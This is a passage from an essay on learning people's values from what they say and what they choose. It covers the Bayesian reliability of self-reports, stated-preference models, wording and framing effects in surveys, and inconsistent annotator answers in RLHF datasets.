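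On Elliott's reading, beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour. A state counts as a desire for sleep because of the role it typically plays in people generally. The interpreter looks for an account that makes a person roughly as rational as people ordinarily expect each other to be, not as rational as possible. If several accounts still fit, further principles favour reasonable desires over unintelligible ones, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

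Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, uses a mass-produced calculator to explain the appeal to people generally. In working machines of this model, a certain hardware state amounts to having a particular number stored in register 17. A defective machine may enter the same state but then process it wrongly. Lewis says the machine still has the number stored, because of what the state does in the other machines. In the same way, Karl might desire fame even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire.

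Unlike the gamer's policy, this account allows her statement to be right and her choice misleading, without anyone having to assume that she is truthful. Suppose that at midnight she is in the state that leads most people to go to bed and to say that they want to sleep. Then she wants to sleep, even though she plays another round. But her friend can't inspect the state, and Lewis admits that it may be unclear which people to compare her with. Comparing her with everyone might give a different answer from comparing her with other compulsive players. Elliott also defends only the account of belief and desire, so an interpreter who relies on Truthfulness has to defend that assumption separately.

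### What speech has that other behaviour lacks

Unlike late nights, words have conventional meanings, and anyone can find evidence that English speakers use "sleep" to talk about sleep by listening to them. But the failed liar relies on the convention as much as an honest speaker does, since she can't try to deceive her friend with words that mean nothing to him. To infer what she wants from what her sentence means, he must also assume that she is trying to tell the truth and is able to. In Lewis's account the convention consists partly of desires to speak truthfully, so anyone who appeals to it has already assumed something about what speakers want. She could explain what she meant by "matters more," but he would have to interpret the explanation too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that any new constraint on what our words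 refer to only adds more words to interpret.

People can also talk about anything. No real observer knows the gamer's whole policy, so her friend can learn more about it by asking about the pill that replaces sleep. But her answer can't help him choose between the planner–reward pairs compatible with her policy, because they all yield the same answer. A better argument for asking is that a sentence can describe such a pair, as "I want to sleep but I can't stop" does. If he assumes that people are usually right when they describe themselves this way, that short assumption gives him a detailed account of her. If he had only her choices, he would have to supply the details himself, one bias at a time. This is a good reason to ask people what they want, but it depends on an assumption that their answers can't confirm.

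Finally, the friend can respond to what she says by asking what she meant, pointing out a contradiction, or no longer trusting her if he catches her lying. How she reacts is evidence, and it can rule out a good deal if he has already dismissed the absurd planners. But even a contradiction shows that she is irrational only if she doesn't value contradicting herself. A commenter on Armstrong's second post made the same point about money pumps, which are sequences of trades that drain money from someone with circular preferences. A person who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. Similarly, the threat of losing her friend's trust gives the gamer a reason to be honest only if she cares about keeping it, which is already a claim about what she values.

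## What must be assumed about statements before they can settle the question

Suppose the gamer's friend thinks that she either values sleep and plans badly or values games and plans well. Both hypotheses fit her late nights equally well, so he starts at even odds. She then tells him on five occasions that she would rather sleep. If he assumes that she describes her preferences correctly more often than not, he can use these statements to decide between the hypotheses.

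Suppose each report has probability q of being correct, whichever hypothesis is true, and that a mistake in one report makes a mistake in another no more likely. If she values sleep, the chance that she says so all five times is q⁵. If she values games, the chance that she says she values sleep all five times is (1 − q)⁵. The odds in favour of sleep are therefore (q/(1 − q))⁵.

| q | Odds for sleep after five reports | Probability that she values sleep |
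|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 59,049 | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

A gamer who is wrong nine times in ten is just as informative as one who is right nine times in ten, as long as her friend knows which she is, but he can't learn this from her reports alone. Suppose he thinks that q, the chance that a given report is true, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If she says five times that she values sleep over games, he will be convinced that she is consistent, but the odds that she does value sleep more stay at 1 to 1. A reliable gamer who values sleep and an unreliable one who values games are equally likely to give those reports. The same is true for any beliefs about q that are symmetric around 0.5. He breaks the symmetry by assuming that people report accurately more often than not.

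If he leans only slightly towards trusting her, her reports may not make him much more confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 5/8 chance that q is 0.9 and a 3/8 chance that it is 0.1. Her average accuracy is then 0.6, as in the third row of the table, but five reports make him only 62.5 per cent confident, and five hundred would make him no more so. Her mistakes in the third row are independent and tend to cancel out, but here they don't because they come from a lasting trait. Similarly, if she is repeating a sentence she settled on years ago, her five reports count as one, and at q = 0.6 he should be only 60 per cent confident.

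This doesn't contradict the theorem that every compatible planner–reward pair yields exactly what she says. The number q reflects how much weight her friend gives to pairs in which her words match her values, and isn't part of her policy. Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions* that an observer can add an assumption like this as an extra update after each observation or build it into the prior probabilities. Both methods give the same results, though one may be much easier to compute.

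*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about archives of passive observations. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is. "Direct, reliable preference declarations" can distinguish the two worlds. But the archive can't show that the declarations are reliable, so someone has to assume their reliability or find other grounds for it.

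Even with a correct assumption about q, the friend learns only the direction of her preference. He still doesn't know whether she would give up ten minutes of play or a whole evening of it for an hour's sleep, or why she keeps playing.

### Conditions on her reports

The calculation relies on several conditions that are easy to overlook:

- She and her friend mean the same thing by her words.
- Her reports are right more often than chance, whichever preference she has.
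- Whatever distorts her choices doesn't also distort her reports.
- Her reports cover the case in dispute.
- Someone can describe briefly when to trust reports like hers.

Repeated reports don't correct a misunderstanding about words, because she uses the same words each time. Suppose there is one chance in five that she uses "I'd rather sleep" to mean only that sleep would be better for her, which she would say whatever she preferred. Then even if q is 0.9 when her friend understands her correctly, five reports give odds of about 3.4 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. He can reduce this risk by asking her to use the same phrase about choices where nothing is in dispute.

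Her reports must also be accurate whether she values sleep or games, because the strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more likely she is to make it when it is true than when it is false. If she values sleep, she may say so 90 per cent of the time. But if sleep is the respectable answer, she may also say she values it 80 per cent of the time when she values games. Each report then multiplies the odds that she values sleep by only 0.9/0.8, and five reports raise her friend's confidence from 50 per cent to 64 per cent.

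The hypothesis that she values sleep already includes a fault in her planning, so her friend has to assume that this fault doesn't affect what she says. That is plausible if he asks on Sunday afternoon, but less so in the middle of a match. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how a shared distortion can go undetected in people's answers. It models the log-odds that someone picks one option over another as a default tendency plus her attention multiplied by the difference in value. Suppose the gamer picks "sleep" over "games" in 73 per cent of quick questionnaires (log-odds of about 1). With attention set at 1, she might value sleep more by 1 and have no default, or value games more by 1 and have a default of 2 towards ticking "sleep." For any ranking of the options, some set of defaults will fit the answers, and neither more answers nor a larger model can remove the ambiguity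 by itself.

A statement must also cover the choice in question. A commenter on Armstrong's *Using lying to detect human values* (2018) called "I value animals" pretty worthless and thought "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found something similar when comparing what people said they wanted from AI systems with the responses they rewarded. Their general priorities matched the broad qualities they rewarded, but on average were almost unrelated to the text features that the researchers used as stand-ins for those qualities. Specific requests about length did track how much weight people gave it. So the friend may learn little from "sleep first" about what to do during a tournament final, while "stop me at eleven, even during tournaments" covers that case.

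The description must be short because, as Armstrong argued, simplicity helps only once the observer has assumed that certain reports are true. He conceded that if their truth depends on the context, this "destroys the work of the simplicity prior."

One account of the gamer is that she wants sleep but chooses wrongly at midnight. Another is that she wants games but misreports what she wants when the subject is health. If her friend assumes that reports are always right, he can reject the second account. If he allows exceptions, each one takes ten bits to describe and so divides an account's weight by 1,024. The first account needs an exception for her choices and the second needs one for her reports, so both weights fall by the same factor and the odds are even again.

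A short rule would still help the observer if he adopts it before the dispute, such as believing what people say in private to someone who gains nothing from the answer. Armstrong's idea of asking people which reports are genuine is less promising, because Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values change with trivial things such as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong adds that an observer has to balance the assumption about regret against others, or he will create a system that only minimises regret. To help the gamer, such a system might teach her not to mind being tired.

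### Asking people what they expect

Economists face a milder version of the friend's problem, because they usually assume that people choose rationally given what they believe. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even then, more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. When outcomes are uncertain, choices also depend on what people expect to happen, so Manski (2004) argued in *Measuring Expectations* that economists should ask people what they expect.

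One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine one of two preferences with one of three expectations about which offers the other player will accept. With $12 to divide, they would make these offers:

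| What the proposer wants | Expects acceptance to rise from 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| Good payoffs for both players, equally | $6 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer half. The selfish proposer in the middle column thinks an offer of $4 has an even chance of acceptance, which would earn her $4 on average. An offer of $6 would earn her $6 for certain, so she splits the money evenly even though she doesn't care about fairness.

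A researcher can find out which column proposers belong to by asking them what they expect. Their offers then reveal their preferences in the two outer columns, but in the middle column both types offer $6, so the researcher would have to change the game to tell them apart.

Economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible, because young people deciding whether to go to college would have to work out what a degree will earn them, a question on which labour economists disagree. A wrong assumption can also mislead the researcher badly. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

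Having people's reported expectations helps researchers because they no longer need to assume that those expectations are accurate. They do need to assume that the reports faithfully describe what people expect, and they still need to make assumptions about preferences that they can't test.

Researchers can also compare forecasts with events. In a survey that Manski helped to run, American men in the labour force put the chance that they would lack health insurance a year later at 15 per cent on average, and 15 per cent of a new sample of men did lack it. The original group put the chance of a burglary at 16 per cent, but only 5 per cent of the new sample reported one. In another survey, Americans aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before 20 at about 20 per cent on average. The historical rate was 0.4 per cent, though their other forecasts were largely sensible.

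The same people can be accurate about one subject and far off about another, so the friend shouldn't assume that the gamer is reliable about sleep just because she is reliable about train times. These comparisons also don't quite test whether the reports were faithful. Some of the teenagers may have expected to die young, and others may have said "50 per cent" to mean they had no idea.

Manski didn't discuss asking people about their preferences, because he had no experience with it. His case for asking is harder to make for preferences. A researcher can check a year later who has health insurance, but no later event will show what the gamer valued.

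### Fitting statements and choices together

Transport economists use stated preferences, and some fit them together with actual choices in a single model. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) applies this method to a Japanese rail route. Four of the route's 26 daily trains had better carriages, which cost passengers no more and always sold out. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains. Past trips couldn't show this, so the researchers also asked travellers to rank train, bus and car under hypothetical timetables.

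They described the utility of each way of travelling with two equations:

- Actual choices: U = βx + αw + ε
- Stated choices: U = βx + γz + ε′

Here x includes travel time and cost, and β measures how much each matters. Because β appears in both equations, the model assumes that travellers make the same trade-offs between time and money when they answer questions as when they travel. The term αw covers influences specific to actual choices, and γz covers both the biases of stated answers and the appeal of the new service. The last terms are random noise. The scale parameter μ reflects the relative amounts of noise in the two equations and is below 1 if the stated answers are noisier.

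This gives one answer to how much more or less reliable statements are than choices, which the Boltzmann model left open. The researchers estimated μ at 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the two sources were about equally noisy. But they could estimate μ only by assuming that the trade-offs were the same in both.

The evidence for that assumption was thin. An hour on the main leg of a business trip was worth about 1,500 yen judging by actual choices, 400 yen by stated answers and 560 yen in the combined model. The travel time estimates were too imprecise to show whether the two sources agree, and the gap between 1,500 and 400 yen could be due to chance.

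The general appeal of each way of travelling, apart from time and cost, differed significantly between stated answers and actual choices. The researchers estimated it separately for each and used the values from actual choices to make their predictions. The appeal of the better carriages came from the stated answers alone. They predicted that running 13 upgraded trains a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year. The model also reproduced existing ridership almost exactly, but this doesn't test the stated answers, because the researchers had set the constants to produce that match.

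When statements and choices disagreed about a transport mode's general appeal, the researchers went with the choices, which is the opposite of the override claim. This makes sense for a railway that needs to know how many seats to provide, but it would make less sense if the researchers wanted to know which journeys travellers would be glad to have made.

The method also has trouble with reports that share a cause. According to *Combining RP and SP data*, a popular way of fitting such models treats all observations as independent, which isn't strictly valid when one person answers several questions. Researchers can at least test whether stated and actual choices fit the same underlying preferences. *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a guide from the survey company SurveyEngine, describes such a test and advises against combining the two kinds of data if they fail it. The gamer's data would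 presumably fail, because her statements and her choices rank sleep and games in opposite orders, but the test wouldn't show which ranking was really hers.

### A lie detector for values

In his post on lying, Armstrong proposed the kind of lie detector mentioned earlier, which would learn from lies about facts and then judge statements about values. People often grimace or hesitate when they claim values they obviously don't have. Armstrong found this puzzling, since nobody could ever check such a claim. His explanation is that people have a model of their own values and also use it to interpret others, so their values feel like facts to them, and lying about values triggers the same responses as lying about facts. He calls this resemblance a normative assumption.

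Research on lie detection gives limited support to this assumption. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to recognise lies in written opinions, memories and plans. They reported record results when the training data included the kind of statement being tested, but not when they trained the model on two kinds and tested it on the third. Armstrong's proposal depends on that sort of transfer. Detectors can also lose accuracy on new samples of the same kind of statement. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, correctly classified more than 80 per cent of people who wrote about their weekend plans, but only 63 per cent in a new sample.

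Of these statements, the opinions that Loconte and colleagues used are the closest to claims about values, and they show why the truth is hard to record. Participants wrote genuine or false opinions on request, so the researchers had to take the participants' word for which ones they held.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post raised a more basic objection, that most of the people he had seen claim values they obviously lacked weren't lying. They sincerely believed that they were kind or loved animals, and failed to notice when their behavior suggested otherwise. The psychologist Aldert Vrij (2011) made a similar point in reply to von Hippel and Trivers's theory that people become effective liars by deceiving themselves. He said that people who believe their own stories are not lying. If the theory is right, a detector would do worst with the people who had most to gain from a false account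 of their values. Vrij also argued that research contradicts the claim that people are good at detecting lies. That makes the puzzle Armstrong started from less striking, because people remember the bad liars they caught and never hear about the good ones.

Self-deception limits how much lie detection can help. As a rough illustration, suppose that 60 per cent of the gamer's reports are true, and that half of the false ones are lies and half are honest mistakes. If a detector that is right 63 per cent of the time classifies one of her reports as sincere, the probability that it is true rises from 60 to 65 per cent. A perfect detector would raise it only to 75 per cent, because it would still classify the honest mistakes as sincere.

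Armstrong could reply that a sincere report of this kind isn't a mistake. In the same post he writes that we use people's models of themselves to define their values, so a man who sincerely thinks of himself as an animal lover would value animals no matter how he treats them. That reply would defend using the lie detector, but only by bringing back a version of the claim that statements define values.

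## Wording, framing and order of questions

The argument for letting statements override choices assumes that the gamer prefers either sleep or games before anyone asks her. If she does, her friend's wording shouldn't matter much, and she should give opposite answers to "Should I stop you playing after eleven?" and "Should I let you play after eleven?" In surveys, people often don't give opposite answers to pairs of questions like these.

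A *wording effect* is a difference in answers that arises when researchers use different words for what they take to be the same question. A *framing effect* is a wording effect in which the versions describe the same outcomes from different sides, for example as lives saved or lives lost. An *order effect* is a difference in answers that arises from the questions a person answered earlier.

Wording, framing and order push answers in a particular direction, while random inconsistency doesn't. A careless respondent's answers will vary even when the question stays the same, and her errors will tend to cancel out. A respondent who has really changed her mind should keep her new answer and give it under the old wording too. Researchers can separate the question's effect from the other two by splitting a sample at random and giving each half a different version. Carelessness and changes of mind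 should affect both halves about equally, so a large gap between the halves must come from the question.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 54 per cent would forbid the speeches but 75 per cent would not allow them. Macmillan's textbook feature *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's 1941 explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

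Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. By then only about 20 per cent would forbid the speeches, and about 45 per cent would not allow them. Public opinion had shifted by 30 points or more, but the gap between the two wordings was about as large as before.

Other effects are less dependable. Schuman and Presser found a similar gap for cigarette advertising on television, but none between a question about "abortion" and one about "ending a pregnancy." They also repeated a 1948 experiment on question order. Americans were much more willing to admit Communist reporters if they were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American ones. Presumably the earlier question made them think about fairness. But when Schuman and Presser studied order effects more generally, some failed to replicate, others were larger or smaller than expected, and they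 found no simple explanation.

The answer options also affect what people report. When interviewers asked whether local courts were too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals, 6.8 per cent of people said they didn't know, but 29 per cent said they didn't have enough information when the question offered that answer. The General Social Survey's *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that adding such an option to a question about the courts had an effect in 1974, and that the effect generally appeared again in 1982.

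Schuman and Presser also asked about the Monetary Trade Bill, a real proposal that they expected almost nobody to have heard of. They concluded that roughly 30 per cent of the public will give an opinion on a law they know nothing about if the question doesn't offer "don't know." These people had no view of the bill before the interview, so premise 1 fails for them. But they guessed what the bill was about from its name and answered sensibly based on that guess, so their answers weren't random.

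### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from a scenario the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which officials must choose between two programmes to fight a disease. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave a version of it to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 for certain. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die, and some read a parallel story about a nuclear accident.

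Both programmes save 200 people on average, whichever way the question describes them. These are the percentages who chose the gamble in the first such scenario they saw:

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Most of the philosophers knew about framing effects, and 13 per cent claimed expertise in them, but neither familiarity nor expertise detectably reduced the effect. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the other half but showed the effect just as strongly.

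The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these people may be reasoning well. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 people will die" means at least 600, then the certain option is better under the first wording than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts, who presumably know that the numbers are exact, should then show a smaller effect. They add that people who saw a second scenario with the opposite wording answered closer to 50–50, although the sentences still meant the same. This counts against Mandel's explanation here, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some other reading could make the answers rational.

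The same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, had already found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of moral dilemmas shifted philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Their later experiment confirmed this using cases about a runaway boxcar. In the "switch" case, someone saves five people by diverting the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. In the "push" case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of it, and in the "drop" case by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switching averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first but 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed one of the other cases.

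Another of the 2012 findings did not replicate in the later experiment. It concerned the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading cases in one order and 46 per cent after reading them in the other. In the later experiment the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Philosophers' general principles may therefore be more stable than their verdicts on particular cases. But in the later experiment, their views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face did depend on whether they had read about a push or a trapdoor.

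### Choosing and pricing

In the examples so far, different people usually answered the different versions. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described a reversal that can occur within one person. Someone may choose A over B, but give B the higher number when evaluating each separately.

The classic cases involve bets. Suppose one bet offers an 80 per cent chance of £5 and another a 10 per cent chance of £40, so that each is worth £4 on average. A person may choose the first bet but ask a higher price to sell the second. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. If the person had a single value for each bet and both procedures measured only that value, the two rankings would agree except for random errors. Systematic reversals therefore mean that at least one of the procedures affects the answers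 people give.

### Distorted or constructed

These results could mean that the gamer has a stable preference and the question distorts how she expresses it. Or they could mean that she has no complete ranking to report and puts one together from whatever seems relevant when someone asks. Slovic called this second possibility the construction of preference.

Her answers alone won't show which is right. Suppose she consistently rates an early night at 70 out of 100 under one wording and 50 under another. She may value it at 60, with the wordings shifting her answer by 10 in opposite directions. She may value it at 70, with the second wording lowering her answer by 20, or at 50, with the first raising it by 20. Or she may value it at 70 when she thinks about it one way and 50 when she thinks about it another, and otherwise place no particular value on it. More answers can't by themselves separate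 the distortion from the value, as with her possible default towards ticking "sleep" in a questionnaire, so an observer who treats one wording as neutral is assuming that it is.

Correlations between answers can help show whether two wordings measure the same attitude. Holleman (1999) tested this for "forbid" and "allow", and asked whether the asymmetry between them arises when people locate their attitude or when they convert it into one of the answers on offer. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports that people translate similar attitudes into different answers, and that both kinds of question are equally valid. This favours distortion, at least for these verbs. Someone mildly opposed to the speeches might say "no" to both questions because saying "yes" to "forbid" sounds more drastic. Even so, a government deciding whether to ban the speeches needs to know where mild opposition turns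 into support for a ban, and the two questions give different answers about where that happens.

Construction better describes the answers about the Monetary Trade Bill, while the disease problem could fit either description. People may also construct their rankings from stable likes and dislikes. The gamer may have hated being tired and loved her team for years without ever weighing one against the other. If so, a question that mentions work tomorrow will get a different ranking from one that mentions her teammates, and both rankings will reflect things she cares about.

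The override claim is weaker on either reading. If questions help create her preference, premise 1 is false in those cases. If they distort a preference she already has, premise 1 can still be true, but premise 3, that her listener interprets her words correctly, is false unless he knows how large the distortion is.

What an AI system should do when it asks people what they want depends on which reading is right. If questions distort preferences, the system should estimate the bias its wording introduces and correct for it. If questions construct preferences, there may be no correct value to recover, and the system partly chooses the preference when it chooses its wording. A system that always described medical options in terms of deaths could get highly consistent answers and conclude that its users like to gamble, while an identical system that described survivors would conclude that they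 avoid risk.

### Answers that train AI systems

Developers already collect such answers on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, and that developers disclose too little about how they run it.

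Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed people's answers. Their participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. Learning people's preferences from these comparisons requires an assumption about how people make them. The assumption could be that people prefer the path that has collected more points so far (the one with the higher *partial return*), or the path whose moves fall least short of the best available ones (the one with less *regret*). A detour to pick up a coin can have a higher partial return but more regret than driving straight towards the destination.

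Showing people the points or regret next to the paths, or training them to calculate either quantity, moved their answers significantly towards the matching assumption. In a new game, people trained on points still leaned towards points, but training on regret made no measurable difference, perhaps because the training tired them.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, those asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" gave answers significantly closer to partial return than those asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third assumption, about expected outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards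 regret.

Everyone in these experiments had learned the same scoring rules, so the results show that answers can change while the values behind them stay fixed. This is close to a pure case of distortion, but only because the researchers supplied the values. In most of the experiments, the learner also recovered the scoring rules more accurately from the influenced answers. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the scoring rules, so if a developer trains people to fit an assumption, the good fit isn't evidence that the assumption was true of them.

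Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, kept the question the same. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them.

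On average, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers to a repeated case differed from the person's most common answer. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the trade-offs were harder. Keswani and colleagues infer from patterns like this that the changes are not just random noise. That doesn't quite follow, because the Boltzmann model, which treats every slip as random, also predicts more reversals when two options are close in value.

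The researchers have better evidence that some people changed how they decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models. About half the participants came to rely on fewer features as the study went on. A developer should probably trust the earlier answers if these participants were getting tired, but the later ones if they were working out what mattered to them. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers conclude that developers will have to ask people for their reasons, although people can also be wrong about those.

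AI models trained on each person's own choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the most stable group.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should settle this question before they decide how to combine annotators' answers. They distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, where a person answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related.

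In PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI conversations, researchers found 44 cases in which one person rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user said hello and the AI said hello back. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 57 per cent of the cases as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only ratings selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of what a person could have a preference about. For example, they counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they thought it gave nobody a basis for a preference.

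In a second collection, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning, and 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing. The wording seems to have affected the ratings, but it is unclear by how much, because annotators never rated an identical request twice, which would have shown how much their ratings vary anyway.

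Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of annotators also rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to show that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency as well as adding noise. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators would produce better AI systems.

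### Averaging, filtering and reconciling

Averaging answers across several wordings removes distortion only if the distortions in the chosen wordings cancel out. In the 1970s replications, 20 per cent would forbid the speeches and 45 per cent would not allow them, which gives an average of about 33 per cent in favour of restricting them. But the result depends on which wordings are included. If the researchers added another strong verb that also got 20 per cent, the average would fall to 28. If people construct their answers, the average may also describe a view that nobody holds under any wording.

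A stricter method is to keep only answers that survive rewording. Suppose everyone who would forbid the speeches would also not allow them. Then 20 per cent would restrict them under either wording, 55 per cent would permit them under either, and 25 per cent would give an answer that depends on the verb. Without that last group, 27 per cent favour restriction. The remaining answers are more trustworthy as reports of a settled view, but the method gives no information about the people it drops, some of whom may have weak preferences worth respecting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts can have a real but weak preference.

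An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded can also be misleading, since the gamer may give the respectable answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable beside one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive," though the two are answering different questions.

Both methods require someone to decide which differences between questions are irrelevant. Perhaps forbidding a speech is worse than not allowing it, because it suggests that the government will look for speakers to punish. If so, someone can consistently answer "no" when asked whether to forbid the speech and "no" when asked whether to allow it. In a clearer example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it if asked about outcomes, but may say that buying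 the ticket was a mistake if asked about decisions. Both answers are correct, so averaging them would lose information.

The person herself could make this judgement. Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI system might show people where their answers to repeated cases conflict. If the gamer has agreed both that her friend should stop her at eleven and that he should let her play on, he can point out the conflict. She may explain that she was thinking of work nights in one case and weekends in the other, or decide that one answer was a mistake. He still chooses which answers to present as conflicting, but she can disagree that they conflict.

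How she resolves the conflict may depend on the order in which he raises her two answers, however. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 24 per cent of people who saw the switch case first gave it the same rating as the push case, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw it second. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker apparently adjusted their view of the switch to match, while those who had already approved of the switch felt less need to treat the cases alike. So people who want to be consistent can still reach different conclusions depending on which case they consider first. The gamer's friend could raise her two answers in one order this week and in the other order a month later. If she settles on sleep both times, he has better reason to think that the preference is hers and not a product of the conversation.

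## Whether people know what they value

However her friend puts the question, the gamer may always say that she would rather sleep, and she could still be wrong. Premise 2 of the argument for the override claim is that she can tell what she prefers. Psychologists have collected decades of evidence that people misunderstand themselves, but most of it concerns something other than their preferences. The gamer might know, or fail to know, three things:

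- What she wants: "I'd rather sleep than play."
- How much each consideration weighs with her: "Being tired matters about twice as much to me as losing a match."
- What caused a particular choice: "I stayed up last night because my team needed me."

Someone can know that her back hurts and be wrong about what hurt it. Similarly, the gamer could know that she wants to sleep and have no idea why she keeps playing. Premise 2 requires her to know what she wants and, if her friend has to trade one good against another, how much each matters to her, but it doesn't require her to know what causes her choices.

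### Reasons people give for their choices

The best-known case against self-knowledge is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone said no.

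Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing the actual causes. In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which was expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons like "I like the Tide box." A student who said that may really have liked the box and still been wrong about why the name came to mind.

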